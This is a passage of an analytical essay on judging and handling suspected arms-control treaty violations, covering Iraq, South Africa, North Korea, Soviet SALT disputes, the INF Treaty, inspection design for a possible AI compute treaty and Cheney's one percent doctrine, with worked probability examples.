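Models have improved quickly since the workshop, but that does not show that the claims they rate "80% likely" in compliance cases are true 80% of the time. Agencies would have to compare the models' estimates with outcomes, as David Mandel and Alan Barnes did for Canadian analysts. Old cases make a poor test because the answers are probably in the training data of any model trained on the public record. A model that correctly says Iraq's aluminium tubes were for rockets may only be repeating that data. A fairer test would use unpublished cases or forecasts of events that had not yet happened. It would also include conflicting evidence and check whether reordering or rewording the same reports changed the model's estimate.

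### Fabricated evidence

Forged documents, such as those about uranium from Niger, fooled governments long before AI. The IAEA workshop warned that AI now lets people make false text, images, audio and video on an unprecedented scale. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, adds manipulated satellite images to the list.

CSIS, an American think tank, describes how false stories have already affected treaty disputes without sophisticated forgeries. From October 2021, Russia accused the United States of developing biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories. The laboratories did receive American money, but for public health and safety research. In Syria, false stories instead shielded the guilty. After a chlorine attack on the town of Douma in April 2018, Russian and Syrian accounts spread contradictory explanations while international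 inspectors took almost a year to publish their final report. In the meantime, independent investigators used photographs and videos to work out where and when the attack had happened.

Fabrication weakens real evidence too, because it makes incriminating evidence more likely to appear when the accused state is innocent. Suppose a photograph of a forbidden weapon would turn up 60% of the time if a state were cheating and 1% of the time if it were not. If the prior probability of cheating is 10%, the photograph raises it to 87%. If there is also a 5% chance that somebody would fake such a photograph of an innocent state, the photograph raises it to only about 53%. Fabrication also helps a guilty state, which can more plausibly claim that a real photograph is fake.

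Analysts can recover much of the evidence's strength by establishing where it came from. An image from an agency's own satellite is harder to fake than one that appeared online, and an inspector's sample with a documented history is harder still. Counting reports is a poor substitute, since one false story can now reappear in dozens of versions that share no wording. Analysts should count all the versions as one source.

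## Hearing the accused, and why it cannot prove absence

An accused state usually knows whether the charge against it is true, so its partners have good reason to ask. They learn little from a bare denial, as Moscow's denials in the 1980s showed. An answer is more useful if the accuser can check it and a guilty state would struggle to give it. Iraq's explanation of its aluminium tubes was such an answer, because anyone could measure the tubes against the rocket Iraq said they were for.

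A state accused of hiding weapons somewhere on its territory cannot prove that it has none. It can explain what a tube is for or open a building to inspectors, but if the weapons do not exist, it has nothing to produce that would settle the accusation.

### What an empty search is worth

Inspectors can go through one building from roof to cellar and be almost certain that it holds no centrifuges. They cannot go through a whole country that way, though each empty search still lowers the probability of a programme, as the search for a warhead store did. Let *q* be the prior probability of a programme and *s* the probability that the search would have found it. Assuming that inspectors never mistake something harmless for a weapon, the probability after an empty search is:

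*p* = *q*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *qs*)

If the prior probability that a country has a programme is 30%, and a search would find an existing programme 60% of the time, then 30 of every 100 such countries have a programme and inspectors find 18 of them. They find nothing in the other 82 countries, 12 of which have a programme. The probability that a country has a programme after a search finds nothing is therefore 12/82, or about 15%.

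The chance that inspectors would find an existing programme, *s*, depends on how likely they were to visit the right place and how well they looked. If there is a two-thirds chance that a programme would be in one of the places they visited, and they would recognise it there 90% of the time, *s* is 60%. A place counts according to how likely it is to hold a programme, not its area, so visiting one guarded plant with its own power supply may raise *s* more than visiting a thousand farms.

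Inspectors who keep returning to the same places can never get the probability below 12.5%, however carefully they look. If they search the remaining third of the hiding space equally well, it falls to about 4%, but it never reaches zero. The result also depends on an estimate of *s*, which an analyst who assumes deception will tend to set too low.

### Iraq's missing records

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to let inspectors verify that it had. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme and a new body, the UN Special Commission, handled the rest. The Council could lift its severe economic sanctions once it was satisfied that Iraq had complied, but it was not required to.

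In *Cheaters Dilemma*, a lecture that draws on Iraqi and UN records, Braut-Hegghammer (2023) reports that Iraqi scientists advised declaring everything. Hussein Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, overruled them and had Iraq declare only what he thought outsiders already knew. Inspectors soon photographed trucks carrying away equipment that had no use outside a nuclear weapons programme. Iraq denied having such a programme, then admitted it within days.

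Iraq still had thousands of chemical weapons and some biological ones that the inspectors had not found. It destroyed them in secret in 1991, burning them, blowing them up or pouring the chemicals into the ground, and it destroyed many of the records too. When officials began to admit this in 1992, they could not show how much Iraq had destroyed. They said they had feared an attack if they revealed more weapons.

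The inspectors had to subtract what Iraq had used and what they had seen destroyed from what it had made or imported. They listed the remainder as unresolved. In January 2003 Hans Blix, who led the last UN inspections, gave the Security Council an example. Iraq had declared that it used up about 19,500 chemical bombs during its war with Iran, but an Iraqi air force document recorded that 13,000 were dropped. That left 6,500 bombs unaccounted for. A few weeks later Blix cautioned the Council against concluding that the missing weapons existed.

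Small percentage errors in a state's records can leave many weapons unaccounted for. Suppose a state made 100,000 shells, fired 90,000 and destroyed 10,000. If its wartime records undercount the shells fired by 3%, inspectors will report 2,700 missing shells, although none are left. A discrepancy like this is likely whether or not the state is hiding anything, so it is weak evidence for or against a hidden stock. Braut-Hegghammer says that in 1992 inspectors privately told Washington and London that Iraq's weapons no longer threatened the region and that the remaining work was accounting.

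### The cheater's dilemma

The more Iraq revealed about its past weapons, the less likely the Security Council was to lift sanctions, because every new admission proved that an earlier declaration had been false. But continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) named this predicament.

In early 1995 inspectors confronted Iraq with evidence of a biological weapons programme. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, wanted to admit it and end the matter. Kamil objected that Iraq had hidden its biological work inside its chemical declarations, so a confession would reopen every file. The officials compromised, and in July Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents in bulk but implausibly denied putting them into weapons.

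On 7 August Kamil fled to Jordan and began talking to UN inspectors and American intelligence. Officials in Baghdad did not know what he would reveal. They packed documents, microfiches and centrifuge parts into boxes, locked them in a henhouse on Kamil's farm and hinted that the inspectors should look there.

Using captured documents, the CIA concluded in 2004 that the henhouse handover was a real attempt to come clean while saving face, and that major concealment had ended in 1995. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, the chapter on Iraq in Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025), quotes these findings. When it happened, though, the handover convinced Western analysts that Iraq was good at deception and disclosed things only when caught.

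That reaction was partly sound. Iraq had revealed biological bombs, missile warheads and spray tanks that the UN had not suspected, so earlier searches had been worse than they seemed. If analysts cut their estimate of *s* from 60% to 20%, the same empty search lowers a 30% prior only to 26%, instead of 15%. But the disclosures also shortened the list of things Iraq might still be hiding, and a state that hands over its archives is more likely to have stopped hiding things than one that does not. Analysts who consider only what the disclosures show about earlier searches will become more suspicious with each one, which gives the accused good reason to stop disclosing.

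In October 1991 the CIA judged that Iraq was obstructing inspectors mainly to preserve its options for future weapons, and less from fear of exposing past ones. Mahdi Obeidi, who ran Iraq's centrifuge research, had the same impression in the first years after the Gulf War, but by 1993 he thought the deceptions had become more a reaction to foreign pressure. Braut-Hegghammer found that the CIA's view hardened early and that nobody seriously revisited it. A 2006 CIA review, obtained by the National Security Archive (2012), faulted analysts for not looking at Iraq's behaviour "through an Iraqi prism".

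Saddam also had trouble getting his own officials to cooperate. Ministers spent hours pleading with their staff to believe that the order to help the inspectors was genuine. Some scientists hid centrifuge designs and other documents, in a few cases in their gardens, because they hoped to profit from them or expected the regime to fall. Even some senior officials did not believe Saddam when he said that Iraq had no weapons left. A blueprint buried in a scientist's garden was therefore weaker evidence against the government than it looked, because the scientist could have hidden it against orders.

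Pauly thinks this account blames Iraqi mismanagement too much and the accusers too little. Iraq had reason to disclose its past only if disclosure would end its punishment. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, rejected the argument that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations, and in 1998 Congress made overthrowing Saddam official policy. Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. In a recorded private meeting, he told them that Iraq had no hidden weapons, "not even one screw". Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998, and the inspectors left in December, just before American and British air strikes.

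Braut-Hegghammer also says that Iraq had no guarantee of relief, so the two scholars disagree mostly about emphasis. Both explanations imply that an innocent Iraq could easily have behaved as the real one did.

### The last inspections

The Security Council sent inspectors back in November 2002 and demanded a full new declaration. Iraq submitted thousands of pages but left out some historical details it had declared before, because officials feared that a hostile reader might treat any activity with both civilian and military uses as a violation. They also told staff never to mention nerve gas in any communication. Colin Powell played the Security Council an intercepted order of this kind as evidence of concealment. Such an order could well come from an official hiding nerve gas or from one who had none and was afraid of being overheard.

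Iraq gave the inspectors much better access than in the 1990s and let them enter sites without Iraqi escorts. Blix recalled that the Iraqis made an "almost frantic" effort to find evidence and provide people to interview. The inspectors found that Iraq's al-Samoud 2 missiles could fly about 30 kilometres beyond the permitted range, and Iraq began destroying the missiles under supervision. The inspectors found no hidden stocks of chemical or biological weapons. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, reported no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme.

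How much these results should have lowered suspicion depends on where the inspectors looked. The United States had promised to give them incriminating information about Iraq. Ifft concludes that it either shared only part of what it had or had none. If inspectors find nothing at the sites an accuser thinks most suspicious, the accuser should think a violation much less likely. A government that withholds its best leads makes the search less likely to succeed, and cannot fairly blame the result on the other side's skill at hiding.

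In early 2003 Amer al-Saadi, Saddam's chief scientific adviser, proposed ways to settle the remaining questions about the weapons destroyed in 1991. Blix thought this could be done within months, perhaps weeks, though nobody could have accounted for everything. The invasion began on 20 March.

### Did Saddam bluff to deter Iran?

Coming clean might also have deprived Iraq of a deterrent. After the invasion, many people concluded that Saddam had deliberately kept Iran unsure whether he still had chemical or biological weapons. UN inspectors had suggested as early as 1992 that Iraq did not want its neighbours to see it as disarmed. The idea was plausible, since Iraqi officials credited chemical weapons with saving the country in its eight-year war with Iran.

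The evidence most often cited for it comes from George Piro, an FBI agent who questioned Saddam in 2004. In his summary of their 11 June conversation, quoted by The Spokesman-Review, Piro wrote that the threat from Iran was "the major factor" in Saddam's refusal to readmit inspectors.

Saddam's stated reason for keeping inspectors out does not amount to a bluff. UPI's *Saddam says Iran threat to Iraq, docs say* (2009) reports that he feared inspectors would identify the places where Iran could do Iraq the most damage. A ruler with that fear would keep inspectors out even if he did not want anyone to believe he had banned weapons. According to Battle (2009), in *Saddam Hussein Talks to the FBI*, Saddam told the FBI that he had none left and called it a mistake to have destroyed some without UN supervision.

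Pauly found no new evidence of a bluff in the regime's own records, which show officials trying to hide past weapons from the UN and the United States. Iraq also insisted for years that it had disarmed, which seems inconsistent with trying to frighten a neighbour. It let the inspectors back in 2002, but this is weaker evidence against a bluff, because by then an American invasion was a greater danger than Iran. The interviews are not conclusive either, since they survive as an agent's summaries of what a prisoner chose to tell him.

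Fear of exposing weaknesses is therefore a better supported motive than bluffing, though Saddam could have had both. An innocent state with a dangerous neighbour may have the same reason to refuse inspectors, so a refusal alone is weak evidence of guilt.

### South Africa's ledgers and an empty tunnel

South Africa also disarmed in secret. It built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them, and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 without mentioning them. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about them only in March 1993. His government had destroyed the weapon designs but kept records of the uranium it had enriched. The IAEA's inspectors compared these records with the enrichment plant's operating logs and with the uranium itself. South Africa also let them interview former staff and visit the sites they asked for, including shafts drilled in the Kalahari desert for a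 nuclear test. The IAEA found South Africa's account consistent.

Uranium is easier to account for than nerve agent. A plant's operating history limits how much it can have produced, and a dismantled bomb leaves metal that inspectors can weigh. South Africa also faced no threat of invasion and no accuser committed to overthrowing its government, so being open was less dangerous. The inspectors could not rule out that some uranium had never been recorded, but the remaining doubt was small enough for other governments to accept.

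In North Korea the suspicion concerned one site, Kumchang-ri, where American satellites had photographed tunnels and pipelines under construction. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* gives three reasons the site looked nuclear. The crew that had built the country's main nuclear complex at Yongbyon was working there, the amount of excavated soil suggested a space large enough for a reactor, and the dams and pipes could have been for cooling one. A secret reactor would have broken a 1994 agreement with the United States. North Korea said the site served national security but was not nuclear.

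Kenneth Quinones, a former State Department official who had travelled widely in North Korea, urged the United States to inspect the site before judging it. In *North Korea's Underground Construction*, he pointed out that the country relied heavily on underground facilities for many purposes, so tunnels alone were poor evidence of a reactor.

North Korea first asked for $300 million for access to the suspect site, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection*. The United States refused to pay. In March 1999 the two governments agreed on visits and on an American project to improve potato growing. Washington denied that its food aid was linked to the visits, but critics doubted the denial. North Korea later received 600,000 tons of food from various donors.

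In May 1999, 14 Americans spent two days underground measuring all of the tunnels. Most were bare rock, and there was no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment (Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999)). The State Department concluded that "at present" the site did not violate the agreement. *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000) reports that a second team found it unchanged a year later.

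The tunnels' emptiness alone did not show what they were for. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999) quotes the department's spokesman as saying that construction had not reached the stage when relevant equipment would be expected. The measurements were more useful, and the department judged the tunnels, as dug, unsuitable for a plutonium-producing reactor, though North Korea could have adapted them with substantial work.

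The visits settled the charge about Kumchang-ri but left open whether North Korea had a secret plant elsewhere. Suppose the Americans had thought there was a 30% chance of a secret nuclear plant somewhere in the country, with half of that chance at this site. Finding the tunnels empty would have cut the probability for the site from 15% to almost nothing, but for the country only from 30% to about 18%. In November 2010 North Korea showed a modern uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon to three American visitors, among them Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. The plant does not prove that North Korea was cheating in 1999, but it shows how little the Americans could infer from one empty site about the rest of the country or about later years.

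### Who should bear the burden of proof

Evidence often runs out before anyone knows the truth. The burden of proof determines who loses when that happens.

The best argument for placing the burden of proof on a past cheat is that the cheat has the information. Iraq knew what it had made and where it had destroyed it, while outsiders would have had to search the whole country. Keeping records costs a state little, which is also a reason to keep inventories of AI chips. Iraq had created the doubt by destroying its records. If that doubt had counted in its favour, the state that destroyed the most evidence would have been the safest from accusation. Iraq's earlier lies also justified a high prior probability that it was cheating. It had a legal duty to disarm verifiably, because the Security Council had made this a condition of the ceasefire. South Africa showed that a state with a secret weapons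 programme could meet such a demand if it kept records.

The best argument for placing the burden of proof on the accuser is that no state can prove absence, so demanding that proof decides the case against the accused in advance. The accuser can always allege a smaller or better-hidden programme. An innocent state then gains nothing by cooperating, as Saddam's circle had concluded by 1996. Past lies are evidence about the present, but they become weaker evidence over time. Time magazine summed up the CIA's explanation as a belief that Saddam was still lying about his weapons because he had lied about them before. An accuser may also want a guilty verdict for other reasons, and a powerful one can use force to act on its own verdict. Ifft accepts that inspectors cannot prove a negative, but warns that taking this principle to extremes would mean no compliance dispute is ever resolved.

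The burden of proof can be divided between a state that has cheated before, which is best placed to show what weapons it made, where they went and who worked on them, and its accuser, which is best placed to explain why it thinks weapons exist now. Under that division, the 6,500 missing bombs justified keeping inspectors in Iraq, and arguably some of the sanctions, but not the claim that Iraq had the bombs. The burden can also vary with the consequence, as the threshold for acting does, because continued monitoring harms an innocent state far less than an invasion.

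Dividing the burden works only if the accuser says in advance which questions the accused must answer, and accepts that good answers will close them. In 1995 Saddam complained that the UN would close a file and "then start looking for its key". But a cheat can prepare answers to fit a fixed list. In 1991 Iraq planned to admit only what outsiders already knew, and for years it conceded more mainly when inspectors produced evidence. An accuser can reduce this danger by stating its questions but not its evidence, asking for a complete account, and then comparing that account with the evidence. An account that includes things the accuser knew but had not revealed is much better evidence of honesty than one that merely matches the charge.

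## Making the charge and settling it

A government that still suspects a treaty partner after hearing its explanation can keep asking in private, take the question to a joint commission, demand an inspection, publish a charge or go to an international body. Governments sometimes skip steps or take several at once. More people learn of the suspicion at each step, which makes it harder to drop, so the later steps call for better evidence.

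### Asking in private

A government can withdraw a private question without embarrassment, but asking it shows the other side that the government saw something, and often what and when. Sidney Graybeal, a former CIA missile analyst who raised such questions with the Soviet Union from 1973 to 1976, discussed this risk at a secret hearing, published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). He knew of no case in which the need to protect sources had stopped the United States from raising a question and defending its position. Missile telemetry worried him most, because asking about a particular signal would tell the Soviets which signals American antennas could pick up.

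Private questions fail when the partner denies everything and no one takes further action. No other state knows about the exchange, so the denial does the partner no harm.

Governments should resolve some suspicions themselves, without questioning the other side. In 1975 American analysts traced the supposed blinding of US satellites to the pipeline fires that Ifft mentions, so the government never raised the matter with Moscow. American newspapers later alleged a violation anyway.

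### The Standing Consultative Commission

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission to handle questions about the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement, which froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers. Its charter covered "situations which may be considered ambiguous" as well as compliance, so a government could ask about something odd without alleging a breach. The delegations met privately in Geneva at least twice a year. In Washington, intelligence and policy officials reviewed each suspicion, and the president decided whether to raise it.

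| What one side saw | What the other side answered | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet silos of a new design, which would break the Interim Agreement if they held missiles (1973) | They are posts for controlling launches | The United States gathered more intelligence, agreed, and closed the matter in 1977 |
| A Soviet air defence radar that seemed to track long-range missiles, perhaps as a test for missile defence (1973–74) | No air defence radar has taken part in such tests | The activity stopped soon after the question |
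| 41 old Soviet launchers not dismantled on time (1976) | The Soviets admitted it before the Americans could ask | The Soviets finished the work by an agreed date |
| A large net over a Soviet test silo (1977) | The agreement does not apply to it | The Soviets removed the net |
| Shelters over American missile silos (from 1973) | They keep out the weather | The United States almost halved their size in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979 |

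The Americans never learned whether the Soviet Union had stopped a forbidden radar test or given up a harmless practice to reassure them. The commission could end an activity without establishing guilt, which was enough for a government that cared more about stopping the activity than about proving a violation.

The commission could not supply a rule that the negotiators had left out. The Interim Agreement barred the Soviet Union from replacing light missiles with heavy ones but did not define "heavy". On the last day of the talks the United States announced its own definition, which the Soviets did not accept. When they later deployed the SS-19, a large new missile that they classed as light, the commission discussed the issue and then left it to the SALT II negotiators, who agreed on a limit. Graybeal concluded that one side's interpretation could not bind the other.

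He thought privacy let the two sides clear up ambiguities before outsiders declared a violation. But it also kept the evidence of success from people who doubted the treaties. The State Department published a summary of the cases in February 1978, and Moscow objected that this broke the commission's privacy. *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics*, a press report on the summary, said that opponents led by Senator Henry Jackson were far from satisfied. The following year Garn (1979), a Republican senator from Utah, complained of secrecy in the title of his paper, *The Suppression by the U.S. Government of Information Concerning Soviet SALT Violations*.

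The Senate Intelligence Committee expected the Soviet Union to exploit any ambiguity in SALT II, but it called the Standing Consultative Commission a valuable forum. The Reagan administration made much less use of the commission. Everard writes in *Arms Control Discourse* that press allegations of Soviet cheating also made it harder for the two delegations to have useful talks between 1981 and 1985.

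### Demanding an inspection

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The accused member cannot refuse. The executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. No member has ever demanded a challenge inspection.

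*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) argues that formal challenge inspections go unused because great powers protect violators. This explanation fits Syria, which had Russia's support, but not states without a powerful protector.

Inspection can also leave the accuser worse off. Suppose a government is 70% sure that a rival's plant makes nerve agent. The convention lets the inspected state delay entry for several days after the inspectors arrive, so the government thinks they have only a 40% chance of finding proof if the plant does make it. That puts the overall chance of finding proof at 28%. If the inspectors find nothing, the government should still think there is a 58% chance that the plant makes nerve agent, but the rival will announce that inspectors have cleared it. The government will also have revealed which site it was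 watching, and the rival may demand to inspect one of the government's secret sites in return.

OPCW members also have less confrontational options. After the chlorine attack at Douma in 2018, the OPCW sent a fact-finding mission without any state having to request a challenge inspection. The unused right to request one can still deter a state that expects somebody to use it, though that expectation must weaken with each year of disuse.

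### What a public charge claims

Publishing a charge can win over allies and reassure a legislature, but it also commits the accuser to its claim and makes it hard for officials to admit a mistake. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Intelligence Support to Arms Control Policy* contains the classic American statement of the standard of proof, from 1994 testimony to the House intelligence committee. Thomas Graham Jr. testified that the United States required "a high degree of confidence" before publicly charging another party with a violation, and that standards of evidence had to be "extremely high" because his agency was judging other nations' conduct.

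Graham gave no number. If he meant 90%, the formula for the accusation threshold implies that a false public charge is nine times as bad as failing to charge a real cheat. That ratio is easier to defend if the government can still press the cheat in private, because public silence then does less harm.

Governments often publish findings that fall short of a definite violation. In January 1984 President Reagan told Congress that the Soviet Union had committed "violations and probable violations" on seven issues, in a message kept by the Reagan Library. Congress had asked for a report, and Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* attributed its release largely to pressure from three conservative senators and their adviser. One of the seven findings was a "likely violation" of the limit on nuclear tests, and a later president withdrew that finding.

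Taken at face value, "violation" means the accuser is nearly sure. "Probable" and "likely" mean only that guilt is more likely than innocence, so a government that used them whenever it was 60% sure would be wrong about four charges in ten. "Concerns" means something needs explaining, and may be the right word when the accuser is only 20% sure of a violation. None of these words shows whether the doubt is about what happened or about what the treaty forbids. An accuser could state its confidence in each separately.

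The U.S. State Department (2024) lists what it weighs before judging a country, including the exact words of the obligation, intelligence, open sources and anything the country itself has provided. The list does not specify how sure the department must be. In *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, FAS, an American research group that works on nuclear policy, criticised an edition of the report from President Trump's first term for offering little evidence.

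### The 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2013 the United States raised concerns with Russia about a new cruise missile, the 9M729, and in July 2014 it publicly found Russia in violation. According to CSIS, Russia denied that the missile existed until the United States published information about it, and in 2017 acknowledged the missile but denied that its range violated the treaty.

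The United States could not demand an inspection because the treaty's inspections had lapsed more than a decade earlier. The drafters had expected the danger of cheating to fade once both sides had destroyed their missiles. In November 2016 the United States called a meeting of the treaty's commission, but the talks soon stalled.

American officials gave no detailed public explanation until November 2018, more than four years after the public charge, because they wanted to protect their sources. Russia used the delay to dismiss the charge as unproven. When Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, described the case, he said Russia had tested the 9M729 in a way that seemed designed to disguise it. The same design bureau was testing cruise missiles that the treaty allowed, and Russia probably expected those tests to provide cover for the 9M729.

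In The American Conservative's *How Politics Trump Intel in the US-Russia Nuke Treaty Pullout*, Scott Ritter, who helped implement arms control treaties in the Soviet Union as a US Marine officer, argues that the charge never met Graham's standard. He points to the words "assesses" and "appeared" in Coats's statement. In his view, Russia may have tested a new guidance system on a sea-launched missile, which the treaty permitted, and then fitted it to a short-range land-based missile. Russia displayed the missile and indicated it might allow a closer look, but the United States refused to take part and demanded that Russia destroy the system.

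Ritter's innocent explanation is possible, but his argument from wording is weak because intelligence services use "assess" for firm conclusions as well as guesses. Looking at a missile on a stand reveals little about how far it has flown. Russia's change of story is some evidence against Russia, which would have had less reason to deny that the missile existed if it were a lawful short-range one. American allies, who had spoken in 2017 only of "serious concerns", declared Russia in material breach in December 2018. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they relied on American intelligence, but the public record still favours the charge. Even so, refusing to examine the missile was a mistake, because even a weak test would have shown whether Russia was bluffing.

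The United States gave Russia 60 days to comply and left the treaty on 2 August 2019. The accusation was correct, but that gave the United States no way to make Russia give up the missile, and withdrawal freed Russia from the ban it had been breaking.

### How counter-charges blur true ones

During the dispute, Russia replied that American launchers in Romania broke the INF Treaty. Even if that had been true, it would have had no bearing on whether Russia's 9M729 missile did. Counter-charges persuade audiences that cannot check either side's evidence.

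In 2010 Russia published a list of supposed American treaty violations. Ford (2010), in *Russia Takes a Swing at Compliance Analysis*, found that the list seldom named the clause at issue or explained how anyone had broken it. One item counted British missile tests as an American breach of START, a treaty to which Britain did not belong. Another accused the United States of violating the Biological Weapons Convention but also described it as "not in breach". Ford, a former State Department official, was not a neutral reader, but these faults do not depend on his politics. He suspected that Russia hoped the sheer number of accusations would lead readers to assume that some violation had occurred.

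Suppose a careful government charges 60% of violators and 5% of states that comply. Its charge has a likelihood ratio of 12, so an outsider who put the chance of a violation at 30% should raise that estimate to 84%. A careless government charges 60% of both groups, so its charges provide no evidence of a violation. An outsider who cannot tell which kind of government made the charge, and thinks either equally likely, should raise the estimate only to 44%. Each baseless charge therefore makes true charges less convincing, including those made by other states.

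Ford's remedy was to set out the legal obligation, the facts and the reasoning in every charge. He had just criticised the Obama administration's report for avoiding this on some nuclear issues. An accuser can also have its own conduct examined. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) begins with American compliance, though a government's assessment of itself will convince few of its rivals.

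### Going to an international body

An international finding is harder to dismiss as one government's politics, and it can commit states that would not follow the accuser alone. But the accuser has to share evidence with many governments, some of them friendly to the accused, so it may hold back its best intelligence and argue from weaker material.

An accused state's powerful allies cannot always block such a body. In June 2018, at a special session requested by Britain, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to create a team to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Russia, China and Syria voted against it. The OPCW's findings can still be disputed after such a vote. Seven months after the OPCW reported on Douma, WikiLeaks published documents from two people who disagreed with its findings. An independent investigation concluded that the two had misrepresented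 their role, but by then claims of a cover-up had reached mainstream news.

False accusers can use the same procedures. In June 2022 Russia called a formal meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention over its claims about Ukrainian laboratories. The members ended the process in September without formally upholding or rejecting the charge, and a true charge might have ended the same way.

### What delay gives a cheat

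Some American critics of arms control think this patience favours the guilty. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) examines Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty between the world wars, the Krasnoyarsk radar, Iraq and North Korea. Only the radar dispute ended both peacefully and successfully, after more than six years of constant American demands that Moscow dismantle the radar. Germany, Iraq and North Korea offered partial compliance when caught. A commission that welcomes each concession as progress can give such a state years to keep violating the treaty. The study recommends that governments decide in advance which violations are likely and how they would respond.

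This is good advice, and Graybeal had made a similar point in 1979. He thought the United States should raise a question as soon as it had its facts straight, because delay might tempt the Soviets to test its will. But Koch and colleagues acknowledge that they chose only cases with undisputed violations, so their study cannot show how many innocent states a slow procedure protects. Their sample would leave out a case like the Soviet launch control silos, which took about four years to clear up. Koch and colleagues also concede that Krasnoyarsk might have ended differently without Gorbachev.

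Delay helps a violator only if the violator keeps gaining while the talks go on. When the Soviets fell behind in dismantling the 41 launchers in 1976, the United States insisted that no more submarines carrying the replacement missiles begin sea trials until the work was done. The Soviets accepted, which gave them a reason to finish quickly. Negotiators can write this kind of pause into a treaty. A compute cap would need one, because a forbidden 58-day training run could begin and end between two regular sessions of a commission like the one in Geneva.

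### Inspections that no state has to request

In June 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre, an arms control institute at Uppsala University, published a proposal to give an AI treaty its own inspectorate. Andersson Sundén and his co-authors had studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties. The inspectorate would monitor electricity use, chip exports, patterns in cloud computing and data that companies volunteered. An anomaly in the computing data would automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would have to name a suspect.

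The trigger would solve part of the problem with challenge inspections. A small state would not have to offend a great power, and no leader would lose face if the inspectors found nothing. It would also shorten the delay that worries the hawks, since nobody would spend months deciding whether to request an inspection.

But the public may treat the trigger as a charge. In the earlier example of 2,000 sites, the program flagged 9 cheats and about 40 honest sites. If inspectors visited only flagged sites, a visit would imply an 18% chance that the site was cheating, and newspapers might not mention the 82% chance that it wasn't. The inspectorate could also visit 151 randomly chosen sites, without revealing which visits the program had triggered. To the public, a visit would then imply only about a 4.5% chance of cheating, though the inspectors would have four times as many sites to visit. The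 IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year, and few people take a routine one as an accusation.

Governments would also argue over the threshold for the trigger. If they published it, a cheat could stay just below it, and if they kept it secret, an inspected state could claim that a rival had chosen the threshold to catch it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave calibrating the threshold for later work. A state with a powerful friend could still turn inspectors away, and the treaty's members would then have to decide whether to accuse it.

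## Acting on a small probability of cheating

A government that cannot settle a suspicion with questions or inspections may consider using force. Most governments want strong evidence first, but after the attacks of September 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney argued that a 1% chance was enough if the danger was nuclear.

### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001 intelligence officials told Cheney that Osama bin Laden and his deputy had met Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a veteran of Pakistan's atomic energy commission, in Afghanistan shortly before the September 11 attacks. According to the London Review of Books, a Libyan informant had told the CIA that Mahmood's organisation had also approached Libya.

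The journalist Ron Suskind reported Cheney's reply in his 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine*. Suskind's *The Untold Story of al-Qaeda's Plot to Attack the Subway* quotes Cheney as saying that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear bomb, the United States had to treat it "as a certainty in terms of our response". *Summer Reading* (Petzold, 2006) gives a fuller version, in which Cheney added that the issue was not the analysis or the weight of the evidence.

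The best argument for the rule starts from the size of the possible loss. If a nuclear bomb in a city would kill 100,000 people, a 1% chance of one amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, and a government should accept considerable harm to remove that risk. Waiting may not help, because the first conclusive evidence could be the explosion. Competent plotters leave few traces, so a government that insists on strong evidence will mostly catch careless ones.

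Cheney also kept the estimate separate from the decision, so the CIA could go on reporting a 1% chance while the White House acted on it. In this case, CIA director George Tenet flew to Islamabad to press Pakistan's president, and Pakistani officials questioned Mahmood. These steps were sensible even at 1%, because they would do little damage if the suspicion was wrong.

### What the rule leaves out

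A 1% threshold treats a miss as 99 times as bad as acting on a false alarm. That ratio might be too low for a phone call and far too high for an invasion. Cheney's rule applies the same threshold to both, so it leaves out the harm the action would do.

Suppose a government has 300 separate suspicions over several decades, each with a 1% chance of ending in an attack that kills 100,000 people. On average, three of the suspicions are real, so a government that acts on all of them acts wrongly 297 times. It kills 6,000 people to save 300,000 if each action kills 20, but it kills 1.5 million if each action is a war that kills 5,000. Acting on every suspicion saves more lives than it takes only if each action kills fewer than 1,000 people, or fewer than 500 if acting prevents the attack only half the time.

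The rule also fails when either choice could end in catastrophe. Bombing Pakistani laboratories in 2001 might have carried a 1% chance of starting a war in which Pakistan's army lost control of a warhead. Treating both dangers as certain would have required the United States to both bomb the laboratories and leave them alone.

Analysts also cannot reliably tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance. Sherman Kent's colleagues interpreted the same phrase as anything from a 20% to an 80% chance, so a policy that depends on a single percentage point will often be based on a guess.

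### Sunstein's critique

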